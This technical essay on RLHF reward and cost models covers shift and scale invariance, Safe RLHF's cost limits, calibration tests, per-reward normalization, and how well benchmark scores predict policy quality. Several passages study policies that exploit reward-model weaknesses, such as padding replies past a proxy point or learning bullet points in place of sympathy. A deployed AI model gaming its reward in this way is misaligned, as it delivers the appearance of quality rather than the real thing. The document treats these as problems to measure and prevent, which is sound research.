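The number c(x), which is added to every score for prompt x, can be 5 for a question about wine stains and −40 for one about taxes without changing the loss or the accuracy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that preference data can't determine c(x).

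Multiplying every score by a positive number also leaves the accuracy unchanged, because Δ keeps its sign, but it changes the loss. Tripling the scores, for example, lowers the loss on a correctly ranked pair with Δ = 1 from 0.31 to 0.05, and raises the loss on a wrongly ranked pair with Δ = −1 from 1.31 to 3.05. Training therefore favours a scale on which the predicted probabilities match the annotators' choices, though other parts of the training recipe can change the scale. Dai and colleagues, for example, added a penalty on the squared scores in the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF but not in the first.

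A change of scale can reverse a combined ranking. In this example the weight on cost, λ, is 0.5.

| | Reward | Cost | Combined score | Cost, tripled | Combined score, cost tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 0.5 | **1.75** | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Reply B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −1.5 | **1.75** |

Tripling the costs changes the winner from reply A to reply B. Both versions of the cost model rank A as more harmful, so their pairwise accuracy is the same. Both also label A unsafe and B safe, so checking the safe/unsafe labels would not reveal the difference either.

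Tripling the costs has the same effect as tripling the weight λ, so Dai and colleagues' comparison of seven fixed weights is equivalent to comparing seven cost models with identical accuracy and different scales. A weight of 2 did better than a weight of 5, so a new cost model with scores 2.5 times as large could produce a worse policy if the developer kept the weight at 2.

Ranking tests don't detect a change in the scale of the scores. Developers can correct for a single change by tuning the weight λ, as long as they tune it again after every change of model, but this doesn't work if the scale varies by prompt. If costs differ by ten points between good and bad replies about weapons but by only one point for equally serious differences in medical advice, no single λ suits both.

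### Sums and limits are sensitive to different errors

In a fixed sum, a shift in the costs for one prompt cancels, but a change of scale acts as a change in λ.

A limit of zero on average cost has the opposite weakness. Tripling C doesn't change which policies are allowed, because the average of 3C is at or below zero exactly when the average of C is. In the ideal solution, λ falls to a third of its old value, so the product of λ and the cost stays the same. A real training run may take a while to reach the new λ, because its starting λ and step size were chosen for the old scale.

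λ can't absorb a shift in this way. If every cost rises by 2, a policy now needs an average of −2 on the old scale to meet the limit of zero. λ keeps rising until the policy is more cautious than the developer intended, or without end if no policy can comply. If every cost falls by 2, the limit allows more harm.

When the shift differs between prompts, only its average over the training prompts affects whether the policy meets the limit, because the policy doesn't choose which prompts it gets. Adding 3 to the costs for half of the prompts and subtracting 3 for the other half leaves the average cost unchanged, although it may put many replies on the wrong side of zero. Those errors would greatly affect a rule that compares each reply with a threshold, as Llama 2's does. They also may not cancel out on users' prompts.

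Safe RLHF's offset d makes the limit sensitive to scale as well. If all costs are multiplied by a, the condition (average of aC) + d ≤ 0 becomes

average of C ≤ −d / a

With d = 3, tripling the costs loosens the limit from −3 to −1, and halving them tightens it to −6. These limits and those in the table are on the original cost scale.

| Change to the costs | Pairwise accuracy | Safe/unsafe accuracy | Ranking by a fixed sum | Limit of 0 | Limit of −3 |
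|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by 3 | Same | Same | Can change | 0 | −1 |
| Add 2 to all | Same | Can change | Same | −2 | −5 |
| Add 3 for half of the prompts, subtract 3 for the rest | Same | Can change | Same | 0 | −3 |

Safe RLHF was therefore sensitive to errors of scale in its later rounds, which had a limit of −3, but not in its first, which had a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues introduced the penalty on large scores in the same round as the offset. If the penalty shrank the costs, the limit of −3 was stricter than it would have been on the first model's scale.

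### Labels that fix the zero point

The safe/unsafe terms in Safe RLHF's cost loss are a direct remedy for shifts. Each term contains the cost of a single reply instead of a difference, so an added constant no longer cancels. Setting the slope of these terms with respect to a constant shift to zero gives a simple condition:

average of σ(C) = share of replies labelled unsafe

The condition holds for the training pairs if training finds the best constant and the penalty on large scores is negligible. A tester can check it on new data. If annotators label 40% of a test set unsafe, the average of σ(C) should be close to 0.40. The tester should check each kind of prompt separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average.

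Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 replies as safe. Its scores may have been shifted, but it probably also ranked the replies poorly. If only the zero point were wrong, those 94 should have been among the safest replies. Human experts judged about 9% of them unsafe, the same share as among the 786 that Pandit and colleagues' classifier passed. On replies from the newer policy, the experts judged unsafe 5.7% of the 230 that the cost model passed and 6.2% of the 898 that the classifier passed. The cost model was therefore far stricter than the classifier but hardly more reliable when it marked a reply as safe.

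### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues deal with unknown shifts by comparing each reply with a reference reply to the same prompt. They add up the transformed scores:

combined score = Σ log σ(rₖ(reply) − rₖ(reference))

where k runs over the qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The subtraction removes c(x). The sigmoid then turns the difference into the probability that a person would prefer the reply to the reference, which is their definition of "good". If people's judgments of the qualities are independent for a given reply, adding the logarithms gives the log probability that the reply is good in every respect.

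Suppose one reply has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, because the second reply's very high score on one quality makes up for its poor score on the other. After the transformation, the first reply has a probability of 0.81 and the second 0.45, so the more balanced reply ranks higher.

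The researchers trained small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used them to train a version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. They counted a reply as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better both in reinforcement learning and in Best-of-N with up to 191 samples. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so it may share some of their errors.

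Subtracting the reference score and applying the log-sigmoid helped only when used together. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtraction by itself made no difference, as expected, because it only shifts the scores. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the policy worse, because the curve bends at an arbitrary point for each prompt.

A reference reply doesn't correct the scale, however. With the negated cost as a harmlessness score and both reference scores set to zero, reply B from the first table wins with −0.79 against reply A's −1.10. Dividing the costs by three makes A win, with −0.907 against −0.927. The method needs scores whose sigmoids are accurate probabilities, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure that.

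### Calibration tests

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the predictions into bins by probability and computes

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|

Suppose a reward model separates the replies in every test pair by one point and ranks 73% of the pairs correctly. Its predicted probability of ranking each pair correctly is σ(1), or 73%, so its calibration error is about zero. Tripling its scores leaves its accuracy at 73% but raises the predicted probability to 95% and the calibration error to 0.22.

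*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, enters each pair in both orders with opposite labels. On such a set, a model that gives every reply the same score always predicts 50% and has a calibration error of zero, although it is useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures can give good results to models that collapse in this way. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is therefore useful as well. In the example it is 0.197 for the calibrated model, 0.247 for the tripled one and 0.25 for the constant one.

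Calibration on pairs can't reveal whether all scores are shifted by the same amount, because it uses only score differences. To detect a shift in a cost model, the tester also needs safe/unsafe labels. For example, about 73% of replies with a cost near 1 should be unsafe.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model has to pick the best of four replies. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in maths and precise instruction-following. Accuracy is therefore a rough indicator of calibration, but calibration still needs to be measured directly. Thies and colleagues left the effect on fine-tuned language models to future work.

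Scores can also be hard to compare across prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 replies to each of ten prompts, then compared each reply's score with its rank among the 100. A perfectly calibrated model, in this different sense, would show the same straight line for every prompt. The results for most prompts clearly departed from that line, and by different amounts. Ten prompts is a small sample, but a single weight can't correct this kind of variation.

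Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a developer has to choose how much weight to give harm. Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose, not how serious the difference is. If 99% of people agree that a rude reply is more harmful than a polite one, the cost gap is 4.6 points, the same as if 99% agree that instructions for making poison are more harmful than a refusal. Calibration does give successive cost models a common scale, so the developer may be able to keep the same weight from one model to the next.

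### Normalizing each reward before adding

Another remedy is to rescale the scores during training. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several replies to a prompt and rates each one against the group:

advantage = (reply's score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Developers who use several rewards usually add them and then normalize the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, points out that a widely varying reward can then dominate the total, whatever the intended weights.

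*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order by normalizing each reward within the group before taking the weighted sum. It then normalizes that sum across the training batch. In a group that contains only replies A and B, the rewards of 2 and 1 become 0.71 and −0.71, and so do the costs of 0.5 and −0.5. With λ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.35 for A and −0.35 for B, and tripling the costs does not change these sums.

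The same step also removes real differences in size. Had the rewards been 1.01 and 1.00 and the costs 10 and −10, the normalized numbers would be identical, and A would still score higher despite being far more harmful. In a group of two responses, the reward with the larger weight always decides which response scores higher when the rewards disagree. The effect is weaker in larger groups, but a reward that hardly varies on a prompt still gets extra weight. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. The paper notes that this matters mainly for continuous rewards. Reward and cost models have continuous outputs, so it applies to them.

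In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, another small model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit with GDPO. None of the experiments combined helpfulness with harm.

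They also found that a weight can have little effect even after normalization. Cutting the weight on answer length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, because a short answer was much easier to produce than a correct one. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers made the effect of the weights more predictable. Flat refusals are also easy to learn, so the weight on harm might behave the same way.

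*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that replies with equal weighted totals can get different training signals once each reward is normalized separately. To test the combined score, a tester would have to score whole groups of replies and normalize the scores as in training. Normalization also doesn't help with a limit on average cost, because subtracting the group mean makes the average normalized cost zero for every prompt. λ therefore has to be updated from the original costs, including any shift in them.

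Whitened Advantage Summation tackles a further problem, which is that correlated rewards count their shared variation more than once. Olaleye and colleagues normalize each reward across the batch, then multiply the results by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards, before applying the weights. This can turn a positive weight negative. With two rewards weighted a and b, training pushes the less important one down whenever their correlation exceeds

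2ab / (a² + b²)

This could easily happen with NVIDIA's recommended weights. The 340B model's weights for helpfulness and correctness give a threshold of 0.70, well below the 0.94 correlation between annotators' ratings of the two. If the heads' scores were as closely correlated and a developer whitened just these two, training would penalize helpfulness. In a maths experiment by Olaleye and colleagues, the threshold was 0.55 and the correlation started at about 0.98. The average reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose.

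As a side effect, batch normalization gives a reward less weight when its scores shift between prompts, because the shifts increase its standard deviation across the batch. If costs typically vary by 1 within a prompt and the shifts between prompts are typically 3, the batch standard deviation is about 3.2, and cost counts for less than a third of what it would without the shifts.

The results are not strong evidence for whitening. On tool calling with three rewards, whitening earned more training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, but the advantage did not carry over to accuracy on new prompts, which was 0.438 for whitening and 0.446 for GDPO. With four rewards, accuracy was about 0.49 for whitening and 0.52 for GDPO, and plain GRPO did at least as well as GDPO.

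### The experiment that would settle the question

To settle the question, an experiment would need to train policies under the same rule, using scoring models with equal ranking accuracy but different calibration. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) came close with two reward models for coding agents. When used to pick the best of several attempts, they raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but the first model's calibration error was about a third of the second's. In reinforcement learning, the first model produced steady improvement, while training with the second collapsed.

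The first model also had a higher AUC, the probability that a successful attempt scores above a failed one, by 0.095, so either difference could explain the collapse. But Shum and colleagues' standard evaluation computes AUC over attempts at all tasks together, so score shifts between tasks can lower it even if the ranking within each task is perfect.

Two of their other models, which were trained on different ratios of successful to failed attempts, would make a cleaner comparison. On attempts by one coding model, the two had similar AUCs (0.782 and 0.778) and best-of-32 success rates (60.8% and 60.2%), but different calibration errors (0.132 and 0.349).

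For reward and cost models, the experiment should compare two separately trained cost models that have the same accuracy on ordinary pairs and on conflict pairs. Each would be used with the same reward model to train policies under a fixed sum, a limit of zero and a limit of −3, with several runs of each. Independent judges would then count harmful replies and needless refusals. If the two cost models produced similar policies under all three rules, ranking accuracy would be enough in practice. If the policies differed under the fixed sum but matched after the developer retuned λ, ranking accuracy plus a small calibration set would be enough. Differences that remained after retuning would suggest errors that vary by prompt, and differences under the limit of zero would suggest a problem with the zero point.

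## Whether good test scores lead to good policies

A developer who chooses a reward model and a cost model by their separate test scores assumes that models with better scores train better policies, and that two models that do well separately also work well together. Testing the combined score removes the second assumption, but the developer still has to assume that better results on that test lead to a better policy. The developer can avoid both assumptions only by training a policy and judging its replies.

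Several groups have trained policies with different scoring models and compared the policies' performance with the scoring models' benchmark scores. Nearly all used one reward model at a time, so we can only infer how their results apply to a reward model paired with a cost model.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine policies that differed only in the reward model. They sampled 16 replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the replies, and the highest-scoring reply became the chosen one in a preference pair, with another reply as the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a policy on each reward model's pairs and put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the replies of two anonymous models.

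After 12,190 votes, the policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst. A reward model's pairwise accuracy on a separate set of human votes predicted these ratings best, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

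Of two reward models with several heads, the one with the higher test score produced the worse policy. NVIDIA's 340B model scored slightly higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it came last, scoring 1172, while the policy trained with ArmoRM scored 1189.

Nine policies are too few for a precise correlation. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures with the same nine results, so the best-fitting measure may fit partly by chance. Because they had picked strong reward models from RewardBench, the negative correlation shows only that by 2024, a higher rank near the top was no reason to expect a better policy. The benchmark may still separate good models from bad ones.

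Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the policy's performance better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. If this also holds for cost models, a developer should look at the type of harm its cost model detects worst, since a good average could hide it. But they removed unsafe prompts from both the votes and the training data, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about harm.

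### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

A benchmark can predict one use of a reward model well and another badly. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection, with each model choosing among 16 replies from the same language model on tasks that included maths, coding and factual questions. The average quality of the chosen replies correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. This is strong evidence, but the benchmark measures a similar skill, picking the best of a few finished replies.

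The researchers then used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained directly on the same preference data with DPO scored 60.3, and most of the PPO policies scored close to that. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but above a certain level, a higher benchmark score made little difference, and reward models with scores as far apart as 49.8 and 68.5 produced similar policies.

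The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy, some because they had started from a different language model and others because they had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Policies trained with them did much worse, even when the reward models were among the best on the benchmark. Changing the drift penalty did not close the gap. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

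In a pipeline with two scoring models, either one can be mismatched with the policy. Beaver's reward and cost models both started from LLaMA-7B, so either might give poor results when used to train a policy from another family. The match may not need to be exact, however. Pandit and colleagues built their safety classifier on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, kept a reward model based on the original LLaMA-7B, and still trained a safer policy.

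### Two judges with nearly equal scores

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. It compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which write out their reasons before choosing between two replies. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same starting policy, Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

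To find out why, they checked the judges' reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct choices that were made for unsound reasons.

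| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Human votes from Frick and colleagues | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which both the choice and the reason are right. It correlated with the policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

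Much of that contrast seems to come from RRM-32B alone. The paper lists policy results for six other judges, all based on Qwen3 models. Across those six, the policies' results correlate with ordinary accuracy at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65, and with the stricter measure at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. The stricter measure still does better, but six judges are too few to establish a difference of that size. Accuracy was a fair guide to policy results for most of the judges but failed badly for RRM-32B.

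A closer comparison in the same paper supports the stricter measure. It used two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained to choose the right reply and the other to choose it for the right reason, as judged by a separate model. On RewardBench 2, they scored 89.2% and 89.8% respectively, up from 82.7% for the original model. Policies trained with these copies as judges averaged 57.6 and 59.7 on eight tasks, compared with 58.1 for a policy trained with the original. Gaining more than six points on the benchmark therefore improved the policy only when the judge's reasons improved too.

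Most of the reference reasons came from another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which also did the checking for the benchmark results. Ordinary reward and cost models don't output reasons that can be checked, but they can also be right for bad reasons. For instance, a cost model that scores replies mainly by the tone of their opening would still rank most refusals correctly.

### A benchmark matched to its goal

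A benchmark may predict policy performance better when it tests the quality that the policy is meant to learn. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of replies in which both are good in general but only one meets a particular user's needs. They used six reward models to train small policies with PPO and to select replies by Best-of-N. A language model judged the results against each user's needs.

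The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the results was 0.26 for Best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks for personal preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor, citing another measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and exceeds 0.9.

That conclusion is too strong. With only six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers show that each model's accuracy is precise to about three points, but more test pairs can't make up for the small number of reward models. The policies also answered the benchmark's own questions, and the judge used the same personal criteria that had defined the better replies, both of which should have favoured a high correlation. The experiment therefore only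 weakly supports the view that each model should be evaluated with a test matched to its task.

Robot experiments by Li and colleagues test cost models more directly, because the simulator counts the true cost. In the task with a limit of 40 collisions, the cost model trained with Safe RLHF's loss was 82% accurate, and the policy trained with it had about 51 collisions per episode. The researchers' own cost model was 80% accurate, but its policy had about 38. Their method pushes the costs of unsafe behaviour further above zero and adds fresh labels during training, and the accuracy scores didn't reflect the benefit of these changes.

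### Why an accurate model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the weak link between accuracy and training results. A reward model can rank every reply correctly and still train a policy slowly if it gives all of the policy's replies nearly the same score.

In policy-gradient training, the policy raises the probability of replies that score above its average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. If three replies to a prompt have scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, their order may be perfect, but none is far from the average, so the policy hardly changes. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 produce a much stronger signal. Li and colleagues derive the corresponding bound for a cost model:

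(size of the cost gradient)² ≤ variance of the costs × variance of the policy's own gradient terms

The variance in reward has to come from the replies that the policy writes. Two policies may therefore learn from the same reward model at different speeds, even though it has only one benchmark score. High variance doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn well, since random scores can also vary widely.

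To test the effect of variance, the same researchers added a term to the cost model's loss that favoured a wider spread of costs. In a task with a limit of 20 collisions, the policy averaged 18.4 collisions halfway through training with the term and 24.8 without it. Both policies ended at about 18.5, but the one trained with the term earned a higher reward, 23.4 against 20.7. But when the researchers made the term ten times stronger, reward fell to 6.5 and collisions rose to 21.9.

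A combined score has a complication that neither model's own variance reveals. For replies to one prompt,

variance of (R − λC) = variance of R + λ² × variance of C − 2λ × covariance of R and C

Suppose that R and C each have a variance of 1 and that λ is 1.

| Relation between reward and cost | Correlation | Variance of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful replies are less harmful | −0.9 | 3.8 |
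| No relation | 0 | 2.0 |
| More helpful replies are more harmful | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The last row describes a dangerous request to which fuller answers are both more useful and more harmful. Each model gives the replies clearly different scores, but the differences almost cancel in the combined score, so the policy learns slowly on the prompts where the trade-off matters most. At λ = 2, the variance of the combined score would be 1.4, so learning can slow down and then speed up again as λ changes. A developer can check for this before training by sampling replies from the starting policy and calculating this variance for each kind of prompt over the expected range of λ.

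Low variance isn't always a fault, since some replies are about equally good overall. Its effect also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, for example, enlarges small differences between the replies in a group, but it also enlarges noise.

### How one component changes another's useful range

One component can also affect how far it is safe to optimize another. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training a dialogue model on the sum of two scores, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching the intended type of reply, such as a question. They used a separate set of automatic measures as a stand-in for true quality.

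Each component had a proxy point, the score beyond which further increases went with lower quality. The proxy points depended on how the two components' scores were correlated, so a value found by training with one component alone could be wrong when the other was present.

The limit up to which a score is a good guide may depend on which other score the policy trains on. In an invented example, a helpfulness score is a good guide up to 6 when a policy trains on it alone. Above 6, the policy raises the score by padding its replies. If a second score is also higher for long replies, padding may begin when the helpfulness score is only 4. If the second score penalizes padding instead, the helpfulness score could stay useful up to 8.

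The researchers used constrained training to hold each score near its proxy point, with Lagrange multipliers as the changing weights. They also developed a way to search for these points during a single run. The study provides direct evidence that components interact, but it used a small dialogue model and automatic measures, and neither component measured harm.

### Swapping the cost model and the penalty

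The closest evidence for a split pipeline comes from Pandit and colleagues, who replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a safety classifier, its moving λ with a fixed penalty, or both. Making both changes raised the share of safe replies by more than the sum of the gains from each change alone.

The results for the four combinations, on JailbreakBench and on the researchers' own prompts, let us calculate how much each change helped on average and how much its effect depended on the other change. All values in the table are percentage points.

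| | JailbreakBench: safe | Researchers' prompts: safe | Researchers' prompts: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the classifier, with the moving λ | 14.0 | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| Gain from the classifier, with the fixed penalty | 24.0 | 23.3 | 27.3 |
| **Average effect of the classifier** | **19.0** | **17.3** | **16.9** |
| Gain from the penalty, with the old cost model | 10.5 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
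| Gain from the penalty, with the classifier | 20.5 | 18.3 | 24.7 |
| **Average effect of the penalty** | **15.5** | **12.3** | **14.3** |
| **Interaction** | **10.0** | **12.0** | **20.9** |

The interaction is the extra gain from the classifier when the penalty is also new. It is large in all three columns, and largest for replies that are both safe and helpful. Testing the classifier only with the moving λ would have shown a gain of 6.4 points for those replies and missed most of the classifier's value.

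The average effects on JailbreakBench are too large to be sampling error. The interaction is less certain, because with 200 prompts per policy its standard error is about six points, so a true value near zero is possible. The evidence for it is stronger when the results are expressed as odds, which account for the 100% limit on safe replies. If the two changes had independently multiplied the odds of a safe reply, the policy with both would have replied safely to about 79% of the JailbreakBench prompts instead of 91.5%. But the researchers appear to have trained only one policy for each combination, and a second run might have given different numbers.

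Tuning is another possible explanation. The classifier gives scores between 0 and 1, while Safe RLHF's costs are unbounded, and the researchers chose the fixed penalty's weight, λ, by trial for their own method. In a separate test of that method, with λ varying between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, the classifier scored every reply as safe, but many had low rewards. The mixed combinations might have done better with weights chosen for them, which would have made the interaction smaller.

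All four combinations used the same reward model, so the experiment shows that a cost model's value can depend on the training rule, but not whether it also depends on the reward model.

### When training on reward also reduces harm

The trade-off between helpfulness and harm may be weaker in some settings than the design of a split pipeline suggests. Li and colleagues' language experiment included a policy trained with ordinary PPO, apparently on reward alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its replies more helpful in 72.5% of comparisons and more harmless in 60.7%, probably against the starting model's replies. If both inferences are right, training for helpfulness also made the policy less harmful.

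This could happen for ordinary reasons. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, which may produce less harmful text as well as less nonsense as it learns to write coherent, relevant replies. Helpfulness labels can also contain some information about safety if annotators dislike offensive replies.

The result is preliminary, and the PPO policy seems not to have been fully trained. Its average reward was 2.78, while the Safe RLHF policy reached 4.05. A limit on harm can't raise the highest reward a policy could achieve with the same reward model and drift penalty, because every policy that meets the limit is also allowed without it. The PPO run must therefore have ended before reaching its best result or used different settings. Further training might have made its answers more harmful.

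Safe RLHF still did much better on harmlessness, with a win rate of 76.5%, so the cost model was not redundant. But when the two scores mostly agree about a policy's replies, how they are weighted matters less, and a pairing may look good only because the models' scores never conflict on the test prompts. A test of pairings should therefore report results on dangerous requests separately from results on ordinary ones.

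### Crossing reward models with cost models

To find out whether reward and cost models that are good individually also work well together, researchers would need to use the same recipe to train policies with every pairing of several reward models and several cost models. Four of each would give 16 pairings, and three training runs per pairing would produce 48 policies. Independent judges would then measure each policy's harmful replies, needless refusals and helpfulness.

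The result for reward model i and cost model j can then be divided into parts:

result = overall average + effect of reward model i + effect of cost model j + effect of the pairing + variation between runs

A developer could choose each model separately if the pairing effects were small. If they were large, the best reward model would depend on the cost model, as in this invented example, which shows the share of replies that are both safe and helpful.

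| | Cost model C | Cost model D |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 80% | 70% |
| Reward model B | 72% | 78% |

Reward models A and B both average 75%, so no single score for either could show that A is the better choice with C and B with D.

The recipe would have to fix the procedure for choosing λ, not its value. With a fixed value, a cost model with larger scores would receive more weight, and the difference in scale would look like a pairing effect. At least in the first experiment, the reward and cost models should also come from the same starting model as the policy, because of the mismatches found with PPO.

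The same 16 pairings could show which kind of test best predicts how well a policy performs. Before training the policies, the researchers would record each model's general benchmark score, its accuracy on its own task and the accuracy of each pair's combined score. If combined accuracy predicted the pairing effects, developers could test new pairs without training a policy for each. If it didn't, the researchers could check whether the variance of the combined score explained the difference.

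A pilot using best-of-N would take little compute, since the researchers could test all 16 pairings on the same replies without training anything. A large pairing effect would be a reason to distrust separate scores for the reward and cost models, but a small one wouldn't show what happens in reinforcement learning.
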